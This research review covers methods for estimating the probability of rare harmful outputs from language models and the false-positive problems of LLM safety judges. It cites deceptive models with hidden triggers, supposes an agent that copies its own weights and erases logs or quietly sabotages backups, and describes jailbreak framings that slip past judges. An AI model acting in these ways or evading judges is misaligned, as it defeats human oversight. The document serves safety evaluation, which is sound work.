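The choice of direction matters because QLD improves most on naive sampling when a and b contribute about equally to the event. In Wu and Hilton's toy case, a and b are independent and normally distributed. For a probability of 10⁻⁸, QLD needs around 10,000 samples if the two count equally, while naive sampling needs around 10⁸. If b counts twice as much as a, QLD needs around 28,000. If only one of them matters, the new pairings of a and b don't help. Wu and Hilton chose the direction of the shortest whitened vector that produces the target.

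Whitening makes a and b uncorrelated, but not necessarily independent. When Wu and Hilton gave QLD far more samples, it improved at first but then levelled off at a worse score than the importance-sampling methods. More samples would have fixed an unequal split between a and b, so the remaining error probably comes from the independence assumption.

### Which methods did best

To score the methods, Wu and Hilton took r, the true probability divided by the estimate, and computed the Itakura–Saito loss, r − ln r − 1. It is zero for a perfect estimate. An estimate ten times too low costs 6.7, and one ten times too high costs 1.4. An estimate of zero makes the loss infinite, and importance sampling returns zero whenever it finds no trigger. To get around this, they passed each method's estimates through a curve fitted with the help of the true probabilities, leaving out the token being scored.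 The average losses were:

| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best constant guess | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| Gaussian baseline | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| QLD | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| ITGIS | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| MHIS | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

The constant guess replaces naive sampling, which would return zero for nearly every token. Importance sampling did best, followed by QLD, and the Gaussian baseline barely beat the constant. Of the two importance sampling methods, ITGIS did better on the smallest model and MHIS on the largest. Wu and Hilton think this is because larger models are less linear and respond more to combinations of tokens. That is plausible, but the evidence comes from only three models, and the two methods nearly tied on the middle one. The ranking also depended on the inputs. For example, MHIS did worse than both ITGIS and QLD on Spanish words in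 the 4-layer model.

Even the best of these scores reflects large errors. A method would get a loss of 1.48 if all its estimates were almost four times too low, or if all were about 11 times too high. Nobody could apply the fitted curve to a real problem, because fitting it requires the true probabilities.

### Why look for methods that need no examples

Wu and Hilton remain more interested in extrapolation, although it performed worse than importance sampling, because importance sampling only works if it can find an input that triggers the behavior. They imagine a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, a cryptographic function that turns any text into 256 bits. Finding an input that produces a chosen hash is computationally infeasible, so importance sampling would return zero. But the probability is easy to estimate by treating the output as random, which gives about 2⁻²⁵⁶ for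 any particular hash.

This is relevant to the deceptive models that motivated the research, such as Hilton's example of one that behaves well until it infers that the year is 2032. Randomized test documents might occasionally trigger that inference, but the tester might never find one that does. The hope is that an estimator could use the model's internals to identify, say, three checks that must all pass before the model misbehaves, and calculate how often they would pass together.

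Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* gives a numerical example of a similar case. A catastrophe happens only if three independent conditions hold, each with a probability of one in a million. Multiplying the probabilities gives 10⁻¹⁸, and the essay estimates that this approach needs about three million samples, compared with about 10¹⁸ for naive sampling. Three million is optimistic, since a million samples per condition would yield only about one example of each, but even 300 million is far fewer than 10¹⁸. The main weakness is the assumption of independence. If the three conditions always occurred together, the true probability would be one in a million, a trillion times higher than the estimate.

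Such methods could also be useful in training, since a developer could train a model to lower its estimated probability of a bad output. With importance sampling, this amounts to finding bad inputs and training on them, which developers already do in adversarial training. An extrapolation method could let a developer reduce the estimate without finding any bad inputs.

### Splitting a rare event into steps

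Parulekar and Liu developed a method that works with the model's internal vectors, as QLD does, but doesn't recombine their parts. It adapts *multilevel splitting*, a technique for simulating rare events. If s measures how close the model is to the event and L₁ < L₂ < … < L_K are rising thresholds, with the event at L_K, then

Pr[s ≥ L_K] = Pr[s ≥ L₁] × Pr[s ≥ L₂ | s ≥ L₁] × … × Pr[s ≥ L_K | s ≥ L_{K−1}].

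Each factor can be large enough to measure with a modest number of samples, even when their product is very small. For example, 23 factors of 0.4 multiply to less than 10⁻⁹.

Their version, gradient activation adaptive multilevel splitting (GA-AMLS), uses the target's margin as s, meaning its logit minus the highest other logit. The event occurs when the margin reaches zero. The method works as follows:

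1. Run 65,536 ordinary inputs, record the vectors near the end of the model, and whiten them.
2. Describe their distribution with Student-t curves, which look like bell curves but have more probability in the extremes.
3. Take 2,000 of the vectors and set a threshold that about 40% of them pass. Record the exact share, discard the others, and copy the survivors until there are 2,000 again.
4. Move each vector through 900 small random steps that follow the fitted curves, rejecting any step that takes it below the threshold. This makes the copies differ.
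5. Set a higher threshold and repeat until it reaches zero. The estimate is the product of the recorded shares.

After step 1, GA-AMLS needs only the last part of the model, and it never needs the probability of an input. But it estimates the probability under the fitted curves, which may differ from the probability under real inputs. It can also reach vectors that no text would produce.

The fit of the curves matters most in the extremes. For 12 target tokens from the hexadecimal distribution, Parulekar and Liu found that 8% of estimates were at least a thousand times too low with their usual curves, compared with 92% with ordinary bell curves. The method is also slow, taking 300 to 400 times as long per token as QLD and three to seven times as long as the importance-sampling methods.

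### How the penalty changes the ranking

Parulekar and Liu also replaced the loss, so that estimates of zero could be scored without a curve fitted to the answers. If P is the true probability and E the estimate, their shifted-power Bregman loss is

∫ (t − P) / (t + ε)^α dt, from t = P to t = E.

The small constant ε keeps the loss finite when E = 0. The exponent α sets how much worse it is to guess low than to guess high. At α = 1.5 the two cost about the same, so a tenfold error in either direction costs about 3. At α = 2, with ε set to zero, the formula becomes the Itakura–Saito loss, with costs of 6.7 and 1.4. (These figures include a weight of P^(α−2), which makes the same relative error cost about the same for rare and less rare tokens.)

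They reran the earlier benchmark with both settings:

| Model and penalty | MHIS | ITGIS | QLD | GA-AMLS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 layer, α = 1.5 | 456 | 225 | 67 | 17 |
| 2 layers, α = 1.5 | 453 | 443 | 54 | 51 |
| 4 layers, α = 1.5 | 380 | 707 | 47 | 28 |
| 1 layer, α = 2 | 312,000 | 83,800 | 8 | 670 |
| 2 layers, α = 2 | 285,000 | 338,000 | 2,017 | 20,500 |
| 4 layers, α = 2 | 279,000 | 538,000 | 857 | 4,547 |

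When overestimates and underestimates are penalized equally, GA-AMLS performs best on two models and nearly ties with QLD on the third. When underestimates are penalized more, QLD performs best on all three. QLD tends to overestimate, especially for the rarest tokens, so it incurs the heavier penalty less often. GA-AMLS is closer to the true probabilities on average, but its errors vary more from token to token, and some of its estimates are far too low.

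Importance sampling ranked first in Wu and Hilton's comparison but ranks last here, mostly because some of its estimates are zero. With α = 2 and the ε that Parulekar and Liu used, the penalty for an estimate of zero is about 3,000 if the true probability is 10⁻⁹ and about 30 million if it is 10⁻⁵. Just one of the larger penalties adds more than 100,000 to the average over 256 tokens. The importance-sampling scores therefore mainly reflect how often these methods gave an estimate of zero, and their size depends heavily on the choice of ε. Parulekar and Liu also fixed a bug in the QLD code, which improved QLD's results.

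GA-AMLS's lead at α = 1.5 comes mainly from the rarest tokens, whose true probabilities are the least certain. When Parulekar and Liu removed tokens that appeared fewer than 20 or 50 times in the ground-truth count, GA-AMLS no longer always beat QLD. For the most frequent target tokens, QLD did better in the 2-layer and 4-layer models.

They conclude that the choice of method should depend on the use, and that QLD's high guesses are better suited to an audit for catastrophic risks. An auditor who wants to err on the high side could also multiply a more accurate estimate by a safety factor, but a factor of ten would do little for an estimate that is a thousand times too low.

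### Estimates without any samples

The Alignment Research Center has since gone back to simpler networks. Its working conjecture, the *matching sampling principle*, is that an algorithm that reasons from a network's structure should be able to estimate anything random sampling can, and do so at least as well. The algorithm may need advice about that structure. For example, a hidden backdoor may be impossible to find efficiently without a hint.

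The clearest result so far is in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wilson Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026), which studies multilayer perceptrons, simple networks that alternate matrix multiplications with a fixed function applied to each number. The algorithm starts from the known distribution of the inputs and calculates, layer by layer, the approximate averages and correlations of the network's internal numbers, along with further terms for departures from a bell curve. It does this without running the network on any input.

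Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports that, for networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, its algorithm sometimes matched the accuracy of sampling with less than a hundredth of the arithmetic. The advantage grew as events got rarer. With about as much arithmetic as N samples would take, the algorithm's relative error was sometimes under 30% for probabilities a hundred times smaller than 1/N. In running time, it was often slower than sampling because the researchers had not optimized it for the hardware.

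These networks were untrained, with random weights. Training creates structure that the algorithm would have to find and track, which the center treats as an open problem. Hilton said in the talk that the center had not shown that the principle holds for realistic transformers. Sampling and extrapolation are still the only methods anyone has tested on trained language models.

### What each method needs from the event

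All of these methods use features of a single-token event that other events may lack:

| Method | Gradient of a score | Region of internal vectors that gives the event | Input probabilities | Work to check one candidate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive sampling | No | No | No, only samples | One forward pass |
| ITGIS | Yes | No | Yes, with independent tokens | A forward and a backward pass |
| MHIS | Yes | No | Yes, at least as ratios between inputs | A forward and a backward pass |
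| Gaussian baseline | No, but it needs the margin | No | No, only samples | One forward pass |
| QLD | No | Yes, and it must be convex | No, only samples | A lookup, after the initial passes |
| GA-AMLS | No, but it needs the margin | Yes | No, only samples | The last part of the model |

A judge's verdict on a whole reply provides almost none of this. It has no usable gradient, because the model writes the reply by choosing one token after another. A slight change in the numbers either leaves the text the same or changes a word, and the verdict on that text is either yes or no. The verdict also doesn't correspond to a simple region of internal vectors, because the last vector determines only one token, and a reply of 300 tokens depends on 300 of them. No formula on those vectors can establish whether the reply contains usable instructions for making a poison.

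Checking a candidate also takes much more work when the event depends on a full reply. A 300-token reply takes about 300 forward passes, and the judge then has to read it, so 2¹⁶ checks would take about 20 million passes and 65,536 judgments. GA-AMLS would be impractical with this much work per check, since a target with a probability of 10⁻⁹ requires about 41 million checks.

Knowing the input probabilities is the only requirement that can be met, and it takes a change of setup. Nobody knows the exact probability that a user will send a particular message, but if the researcher fixes the message and treats the reply as random, the model gives the probability of every reply. Importance sampling can then use an altered model as its proposal distribution. Splitting can also be adapted to this setup. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues,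 2026) does this by shifting samples toward partly written replies that seem likely to end in the event.

Splitting still needs a measure of how close a partly written reply is to the event. For a single token, the margin is that measure. For a reply, the ideal measure is the probability that it will end in the event, but *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) points out that before the first token, this is the same probability the researcher wants to estimate.

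## A classifier's verdict as the event

Most harmful replies have no string in common, so each reply has to be classified as harmful or not. In Wu and Hilton's example of buggy code, GPT-4 classifies each program by whether it contains bugs. Anyone with the same version of GPT-4 and the same settings can repeat the procedure without having to define a bug.

The measured rate is then the rate at which GPT-4 reports bugs. Suppose a model writes 1,000 programs, of which 40 contain bugs. If GPT-4 finds 30 of those and also reports bugs in 50 of the other 960, the measured rate is 8%, twice the true rate. Some of those 50 reports may be debatable rather than wrong. For example, the question given to GPT-4 doesn't specify whether a program has a bug if it crashes on an empty file when nobody asked it to handle one, so GPT-4 decides such cases one by one.

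The verdict can also change between runs, because a language-model judge usually has some randomness. Suppose GPT-4 answers YES to a certain program 30% of the time. The program is then counted with probability 0.3 under a single verdict, but with probability 3 × 0.3² × 0.7 + 0.3³, or about 0.22, under a majority of three. A full definition therefore includes the number of verdicts per output and the rule for combining them. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, define a successful jailbreak by the attacker, the model and the judge together, so their estimates hold only for that combination.

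### What the judge reads

A judge can read the reply alone, the reply together with the request, or the whole conversation. Yang and colleagues count a reply as harmful only if some part of it is unsafe, addresses the request, and would help with it. A judge has to see the request to check the last two conditions. A judge that reads only the reply might flag a page about picking locks that a model wrote in response to a question about poison.

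When a jailbreak disguises a request, the judge can be shown either the plain request or the disguised version that the model received. A judge shown the disguised version may mistake the reply for a scene from a novel and mark it as harmless. In *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), which compares judges with human labelers, the labelers saw the plain request.

The verdict can also depend on earlier messages. *AICompanionBench* (Ren, Ebrahimi and Ma, 2026) studies conversations with Replika, a companion chatbot. It defines a conversation as unsafe if the chatbot brings up a harmful topic, or if the user does and the chatbot goes along with it or escalates. A judge can't apply this definition without the user's messages. Even with them, some judges reported physical aggression in a scene that the user and the chatbot were role-playing.

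Some models write out their reasoning before they answer. If such a model works through a recipe for a poison and then refuses to give it, the event occurs for a judge that reads the reasoning and the answer, but not for one that reads only the answer. Angell and colleagues explain how their estimation method could handle either choice.

### The rubric

The rubric is the written instructions that tell the judge what to count. HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests that Mazeika and colleagues released in 2024, comes with a judge whose rubric requires an unambiguous and non-minimal instance of the behavior. A reply that names one ingredient of a poison and adds a string of warnings probably doesn't meet that standard. It could well count as harmful in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, where people rated replies from 1 to 5 and any rating of 3 or higher counted. A rating of 3 meant the reply gave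 some relevant information with significant caveats or missing steps.

Rubrics also differ on answers that wouldn't work. Yang and colleagues consider it harmless to tell a would-be bomber to fill a bottle with water, because the advice is useless. *A Coin Flip for Safety* instructed its labelers to rate whether the model complied, even if its answer was wrong, so they could have counted the same reply as harmful.

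A single line in a rubric can greatly change the rate. Ren and colleagues instructed their judges to count both unwanted advances and sexual conversations that the user enjoys as "sexual behavior". About 48% of the conversations in their benchmark fall into this category. A researcher who counted only unwanted advances might find much less harm in the same conversations.

Yang and colleagues measured the effect of the rubric by having GPT-4o score the same replies under different instructions. Under a rubric that runs from 1 to 5 and is vague about whether a reply has to be relevant, GPT-4o gave an average score of 4.66 to replies that merely repeated the harmful request. Harmful replies from one type of jailbreak averaged only 4.01, partly because they often began with a refusal before complying. The StrongREJECT rubric, which runs from 0 to 1, instructs the judge to treat irrelevant or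 unspecific replies as refusals and to ignore disclaimers. Replies that repeated the request averaged 0.015 under that rubric.

But the judge may not follow even a clear rule. The rubric of JailbreakBench, another jailbreak benchmark, explicitly classifies a reply as safe if it agrees to help but contains nothing harmful. Yang and colleagues tested this with replies that stop after a sentence such as "Sure, here is a step-by-step guide". GPT-4o gave them an average score of 0.961, where 1 means harmful. In one example, it flagged a list of ways to steal a neighbor's puppy in two runs out of three, and an empty promise of such a list in all three. A researcher who cuts replies off after a few dozen tokens to save money could produce many such empty promises.

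The wording of a rubric can affect verdicts even when its meaning stays the same. In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) had four small commercial models judge records of agent runs against a written safety policy. They rewrote the policy, for instance by moving its exceptions to a separate section at the start, and had three annotators certify that the meaning was unchanged. The rewrites changed up to 9.1% of verdicts, on top of the changes that occurred when a judge read the same prompt again. They caused no such additional changes in GPT-5.6 Sol, a much larger model. The 9.1% may be high for ordinary use because Weng and colleagues deliberately included many ambiguous runs, but between 18% and 43% of the changed verdicts concerned clear cases.

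### The threshold

Many judges give a score, which a cut-off then turns into a yes or no. Angell and colleagues use a cut-off of 0.75 for the StrongREJECT judge, while *A Coin Flip for Safety* used a StrongREJECT judge to select replies that scored above 0.5. These two rules select the same replies if 0.75 is the next possible score after 0.5, but they differ if the judge can return a score in between, such as 0.6.

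The choice of cut-off matters most when high scores are rare. Suppose 80 out of 100,000 replies score 0.5, 12 score 0.75 and 3 score 1. A cut-off of 0.5 gives 95 events, 0.75 gives 15, and 1 gives 3. A researcher who keeps the scores can publish all three rates without running the judge again.

Some definitions need two scores. Angell and colleagues also estimated how often models hallucinate or are sycophantic (telling users what they want to hear), using judge instructions from earlier research on persona vectors, which are directions in a model's internal activity that correspond to character traits. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, rated each reply from 0 to 100 for the trait and separately for coherence, and a reply counted as an event only if both ratings were at least 50. A reply rated 95 for sycophancy but 40 for coherence therefore did not count.

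The coherence rule is useful because Angell and colleagues drew samples from models they had altered to bring out the trait, and a strong alteration can make a model produce garbled text. The rule also leaves out some harm, because a muddled answer about a medicine can mislead a patient as badly as a fluent one.

### The judge model

Ren and colleagues' results show how much can depend on which model applies the rubric. They gave 20 language models the same instructions and the same 2,123 Replika conversations, which users had posted on Reddit as screenshots. A human annotator had assigned each conversation to one of eight kinds of harm or to "no harm". The false-positive rates on the 465 harmless conversations ranged from 0.03 to 0.90. They included:

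| Judge | False-positive rate |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, with reasoning | 0.03 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, without reasoning | 0.06 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.09 |
| Qwen3-30B, with reasoning | 0.12 |
| GPT-4o | 0.25 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.26 |
| Llama-3-70B | 0.50 |
| Qwen3-30B | 0.69 |
| Mistral Medium 3 | 0.90 |

Mistral Medium 3 flagged 417 of the 465 conversations and missed none of the harmful ones. A developer who wanted a person to review every possible problem might accept the false positives, but they make the model's verdicts close to useless for estimating a rate. Reasoning greatly reduced false positives for Qwen3-30B but slightly increased them for both DeepSeek models in the comparison.

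These false-positive rates come from 465 harmless conversations that at least four of six screening models had flagged as harmful, so a judge would probably do better on everyday chat. Ren and colleagues selected all their conversations this way, starting from 43,851 snippets. The annotator also revised the labels after seeing the judges' predictions, which may have brought the labels closer to the judges' verdicts.

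The published figures are also not quite consistent. The six screening models are among the 20 judges. At least four of the six had flagged each conversation, so their false-positive rates should average at least 0.67, but they average 0.45. One possible explanation is that the instructions ask for both a safe-or-unsafe label and a category of harm, and a judge's answers can conflict. If the screening used the label and the error rates used the category, the same judge would have two different false-positive rates.

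A model's name may not be enough to identify the judge, because companies update and withdraw models without notice. *A Coin Flip for Safety* gives this as a reason for testing only models whose weights anyone can download. Weng and colleagues recommend publishing the exact version of the judge, the date of the test, the number of repeated runs and the rule for reading the judge's answer. That rule can affect many cases. They gave Gemini 3 Flash 300 agent runs to judge but could use only 245, because they couldn't extract a verdict from the rest. A researcher who counted unreadable verdicts as "safe" would have put up to 18% of the runs in the harmless group without a verdict to support it.

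### When the replies change

Judges can make more mistakes when the replies are unlike the ones their developers tested them on. Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025), in *Know Thy Judge*, gave four safety judges 100 replies, 50 of them harmful according to a majority of three human annotators. They then had a language model rewrite the replies in the style of a story. People who labeled the new versions without seeing the judges' verdicts agreed with the original labels in every case. The judges' error rates nevertheless changed:

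| Judge | Sensitivity, original → story | False-positive rate, original → story | Replies flagged out of 100, original → story |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 0.88 → 0.64 | 0.22 → 0.14 | 55 → 39 |
| ShieldGemma | 0.50 → 0.30 | 0.10 → 0.04 | 30 → 17 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.96 → 0.98 | 0.12 → 0.18 | 54 → 58 |
| WildGuard | 0.98 → 0.88 | 0.12 → 0.06 | 55 → 47 |

The last column follows from the other two. By the HarmBench judge's count, a model that switched to storytelling would have cut its harmful replies by almost a third, from 55 to 39, although the true number stayed at 50. With 50 replies in each group, one reply changes a rate by 0.02, so small differences in the table mean little, but the drop in the HarmBench judge's sensitivity amounts to 12 replies. Rewriting the replies as bullet points had much less effect.

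A judge's average error can also hide consistent failure on one kind of harmful reply. Yang and colleagues tested a jailbreak that presents harmful content as a bad example for educational purposes. Llama Guard gave the resulting replies an average score of 0.082 out of 1, about the same as it gave completely safe replies. A rate based on its verdicts could therefore stay near zero while that jailbreak was working.

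Asking a language model to rewrite a reply might slightly change the reply's content. *Style Over Substance* (2026) avoids this by adding stylistic wrappers around fixed content. It also tested whether the wrappers changed which models looked safest, but couldn't confirm that they did, because the ranking already shifted when the researchers changed the judge or drew new samples.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* tested how well judges classify replies from different models and jailbreaks. The researchers used 100 HarmBench requests, four open models and five attack methods, and collected human labels for 6,642 replies. They compared four judges with the human labels on a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies, where guessing would be right half the time. On replies to plain requests, the HarmBench judge was right about 45% of the time for Llama-3.1-8B and 58% for a larger Gemma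 model.

Moving the cut-off wouldn't have helped much. For a judge called JailJudge, the researchers calculated the chance that a random harmful reply scores higher than a random harmless one, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0.5 for guessing. On Llama-3.1-8B's replies, this chance ranged from 0.48 to 0.64, depending on the attack. The scores overlap so much that any cut-off that excludes most harmless replies also excludes most harmful ones.

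The title overstates how bad judges are in general. The researchers asked people to label only replies that the StrongREJECT judge had flagged. This left out the plain refusals, which make up most replies and nearly any judge gets right. These results are therefore compatible with the much higher accuracy, between 70% and 93%, that Eiras and colleagues measured on unmodified replies. Nobody labeled the replies that StrongREJECT didn't flag, so the study can't show how many harmful replies the judge missed.

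The labels give a rough idea of StrongREJECT's precision. The paper lists 1,437 harmful and 5,205 harmless replies, so about 22% of the flagged replies were harmful. The percentages printed next to these counts are swapped, but the paper also reports that higher harm ratings were less common, which supports the counts. If the counts are right, nearly four out of five "successful" attacks in the sample had failed. The 22% figure depends on the mix of attacks, some of which involved thousands of attempts per request, and precision would probably be even lower on traffic with fewer harmful replies.

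Adding more judges may not solve the problem. On some kinds of request, the four judges agreed with one another almost unanimously but disagreed with the human labels.

### Strict and broad definitions

A definition of harm can include borderline cases or only flagrant ones. *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability* (Ziegler et al., 2022) describes an early project by Redwood Research, a nonprofit AI safety lab, that illustrates when it makes sense to flag borderline cases. The researchers wanted a story-writing system that would never describe anyone getting injured, so they had one model suggest continuations and a classifier reject any that seemed to involve an injury. They also paid contractors to find injuries that the classifier missed and trained it on those. After this training, contractors using a software tool needed 26 minutes to find another miss, up from 13.

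The team found that they could set a very cautious threshold without making the stories much worse. Rejecting doubtful text does little harm in a filter, because the model can write another continuation. But if researchers used the same threshold to estimate how often the model describes injuries, every old scar and "broken heart" that the classifier rejected would raise the estimated rate.

Weng and colleagues tested how strictness affects verdicts by giving each judge two versions of a safety policy that covered the same risks. For example, the strict version prohibited "any violation", while the lenient one prohibited only "clear and significant violations". Switching from strict to lenient changed between 32% and 71% of verdicts, depending on the judge, almost always from unsafe to safe. The effect would probably be smaller on a typical set of agent runs. Human annotators' strict and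 lenient labels differed for half of the runs in the sample Weng and colleagues drew from, compared with about 10% in the full benchmark.

Wu and Hilton's definition of the harmful event is extremely strict because it counts only catastrophes that no model could cause by accident. A clumsy agent that looks after a company's servers will occasionally delete a file it should have kept, but it will almost never copy its own weights to an outside computer and then erase the logs. If the event is defined as copying the weights and erasing the logs, even one occurrence is strong evidence of something worse than clumsiness.

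The strict event would miss an agent that quietly corrupts the backups. A model that can hide its intentions might well use that kind of sabotage, because it looks like an accident. For a model already in use, the lesser harms may also do most of the damage, because they happen more often.

The overall rate of harm can also exceed a bound on flagrant harm. By the rule of three, three million agent runs without a flagrant event would put the rate of flagrant events below about one in a million. If one harmful run in 20 is flagrant, the rate of all harmful runs could be as high as one in 50,000. Estimating that one-in-20 ratio requires a broader judge or human readers, and the ratio could change when the developer retrains the model, especially if the training targets only the flagrant cases.

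## How false positives come to dominate at low base rates

A judge flags some harmful responses correctly and some harmless ones by mistake. When harm is rare, the mistaken flags can far outnumber the correct ones because there are so many more harmless responses.

### The flagged-rate formula

Let p be the base rate, s the judge's sensitivity and f its false-positive rate. A share p of the responses is harmful, and the judge flags a fraction s of those. The remaining 1 − p are harmless, and it flags a fraction f of those. The flagged rate q is therefore

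q = s·p + f·(1 − p),

and the precision, the share of flags that are right, is s·p / q.

False flags outnumber true ones when f·(1 − p) is greater than s·p, which happens when the base rate p is below f/(s + f). Since f is usually much smaller than s, this threshold is about f/s. If a judge catches 90% of harmful responses (s = 0.9) and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones (f = 0.01), false flags outnumber true ones at base rates below about 1.1%. If it wrongly flags one in 10,000 harmless responses, the threshold is about one in 9,000.

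Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, write the same formula as q = f + (s − f)·p, a straight line that starts at f when p is zero. As long as the judge flags harmful responses more often than harmless ones, the flagged rate q can't fall below f, however safe the model becomes.

### A million responses

Suppose a model writes a million responses and its base rate is one in 100,000, so ten responses are harmful. A judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 catches nine of them. The rest depends on its false-positive rate:

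| False-positive rate | True flags | False flags | Precision | Flagged rate ÷ base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 9 | 10,000 | 0.09% | 1,001 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9 | 1,000 | 0.9% | 101 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 9 | 100 | 8.3% | 10.9 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 9 | 10 | 47% | 1.9 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 9 | 1 | 90% | 1.0 |

A researcher who counted every response flagged by the judge in the top row as harmful would report that 1% of responses are harmful, about a thousand times the true rate. The flagged rate in the bottom row matches the base rate partly by luck, because one false flag offsets the one harmful response that the judge missed.

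Accuracy, the share of verdicts that are right, does not reveal this problem. The judge in the top row is about 99% accurate. A program that never flags anything would be 99.999% accurate, which is higher than every judge in the table except the last.

Sensitivity matters much less than the false-positive rate here. Suppose a stricter cut-off reduces the false-positive rate from one in 10,000 to one in 100,000 and the sensitivity from 0.9 to 0.5. The judge now makes five true flags and ten false ones, which raises its precision from 8% to 33%. The flagged rate is 1.5 times the base rate instead of 10.9 times. The judge also misses half of the harmful responses, a trade-off that would be bad for a filter but may be good for an estimate.

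### The precedent in intrusion detection

Computer security researchers met this problem long before anyone used language models as judges. Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000) applied the same arithmetic to software that searches computer logs for signs of a break-in. Its example is a small site with a few dozen users that produces a million log records a day. If two intrusions a day each affect about ten records, the base rate is about 20 in a million.

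Even if the software caught every intrusion, it would need a false-positive rate of about one in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. At a rate of one in 1,000, only about 2% would be real. Lowering the sensitivity from 1 to 0.7 had a much smaller effect, reducing the share of real alarms from 66% to 58% at the one-in-100,000 rate.

Axelsson was mainly worried that the site's one security officer would soon learn to ignore the alarms. He cited research on operators of power stations and paper mills, which suggested that most people stop trusting an alarm by the time half of its warnings are false. False alarms are also a problem when estimating a rate, even though the estimate doesn't depend on anyone trusting the alarms.

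The number of false alarms also depends on the unit being judged. Axelsson grouped the million records into 100,000 events of ten records each. With a false-positive rate of one in 1,000, the site would get about 100 false alarms a day if the software judged events, but about 1,000 if it judged single records. Similarly, if a judge wrongly flags one harmless chatbot reply in 10,000, and counts a conversation as harmful when it flags any of the 20 replies, it will wrongly flag about one harmless conversation in 500.

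Axelsson expected the problem to get worse because faster computers would produce more records without a matching increase in intrusions. Safety training similarly lowers the base rate of harmful responses from language models, but there is no reason it should make the judge better at recognizing harmless ones.

### A safety fix that seems to do nothing

Now keep the judge in the middle row of the table, with a false-positive rate of one in 10,000, and make the model safer in steps:

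| Base rate | True flags per million | False flags per million | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 90 | 100 | 190 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 9 | 100 | 109 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.9 | 100 | 101 |
| 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 |

The first tenfold improvement in safety reduces the flagged rate by 81%, but the third reduces it by only 7%, from 109 flags per million to 101. A count of about 100 typically varies by ten or so from one sample to the next, so the number of flags could easily rise even after a team removes nine-tenths of the remaining harm.

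The team could detect the improvement by judging more responses, but they would need about 13 million from each version of the model before the difference of about eight flags per million was twice its standard error. If the judge's false-positive rate were 1%, they would need about 1.2 billion from each version. With a perfect judge, one million would be enough.

Even these figures assume that the false-positive rate is the same for both versions. If it rose from 100 to 108 per million, the increase would cancel out the whole measured improvement, no matter how many responses were sampled.

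### When the false-positive rate differs between models

The false-positive rate depends on the harmless responses as well as on the judge, so it can differ between models. Suppose a second model gives harmful responses as often as the first but writes more crime stories, so the judge flags two in 10,000 of its harmless responses instead of one. It would get 209 flags per million responses, compared with 109 for the first model, and would look almost twice as dangerous. Even if it gave harmful responses only a tenth as often as the first model, it would still get 201.

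OpenAI suspected a difference of this kind between two of its own models. For the *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), a report on safety tests before release, it took users' conversations with GPT-5.4 Thinking, had GPT-5.5 write a new final response to each, and used automated judges to label the results. GPT-5.5 appeared to make up facts more often. But OpenAI believes that removing personal information from the conversations may cause false positives in this category, and may affect the two models differently. Presumably a detail that was correct in the original conversation can look made up once the text that supported it is gone.

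In the same report, GPT-5.5 did worse than its predecessor on a set of deliberately difficult prompts about hate. The judge considered 86.8% of its responses acceptable, down from 94.3%, so the flagged rate more than doubled. OpenAI traced the lower score to requests to translate hateful text, which its policies allow.

The false-positive rate can also change while the model stays the same. Shen and colleagues point out that a single pair of error rates hides differences between kinds of input, and they let the rates vary in one version of their method. Suppose 1% of harmless responses are about household chemicals, and the judge wrongly flags one in 200 of those but only one in 20,000 of the others. Its overall false-positive rate is then about one in 10,000, as before. If a news story doubles the number of questions about household chemicals, the judge will flag about 158 responses per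 million instead of 109, even though the model is no more harmful.

### What a balanced test set can show

Test sets for judges often contain about as many harmful responses as harmless ones. This is an efficient way to measure sensitivity, but it leaves too few harmless responses to measure a low false-positive rate. If a judge makes no mistakes on 500 harmless responses, the rule of three puts its false-positive rate below about 0.6%. In the example of a million responses, that rate would still allow up to 6,000 false flags alongside nine true ones. To show that the rate is below one in 100,000, a researcher would need about 300,000 harmless responses with no false flags.

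These responses also have to resemble ordinary traffic. Ren and colleagues used harmless conversations that were unusually hard to judge, while a set of recipes and homework answers would be too easy.

An OpenAI experiment shows that a judge can do well on a balanced set and still be unable to measure a rare event. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to read records of its own conversations and decide whether each came from a test or an ordinary user (*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*). It correctly identified between 98.9% and 100% of the tests, depending on the type of test, but it also misclassified 5.38% of 300,000 real ChatGPT conversations as tests.

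The researchers knew where the real conversations came from, so nobody needed to label them. The true rate of formal tests among them was close to zero, so the 5.38% that the judge flagged were almost entirely false positives. On a set with equal numbers of tests and real conversations, the judge would be right about 97% of the time. But if one conversation in 10,000 were a test, it would flag 5.39% of all conversations, and only about one flag in 540 would be correct.

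Williams and colleagues used the judge to check whether their simulated conversations looked like real ones. It was good enough for that purpose, since it flagged 5.12% of the simulated conversations but nearly all of the tests.

### Why repeated judging does not average the error away

Williams and colleagues found that many of the real conversations the judge had misclassified as tests involved users informally trying out the model's abilities or asking for help with school assignments. Homework questions look like exam questions, so running the judge repeatedly doesn't remove this kind of error.

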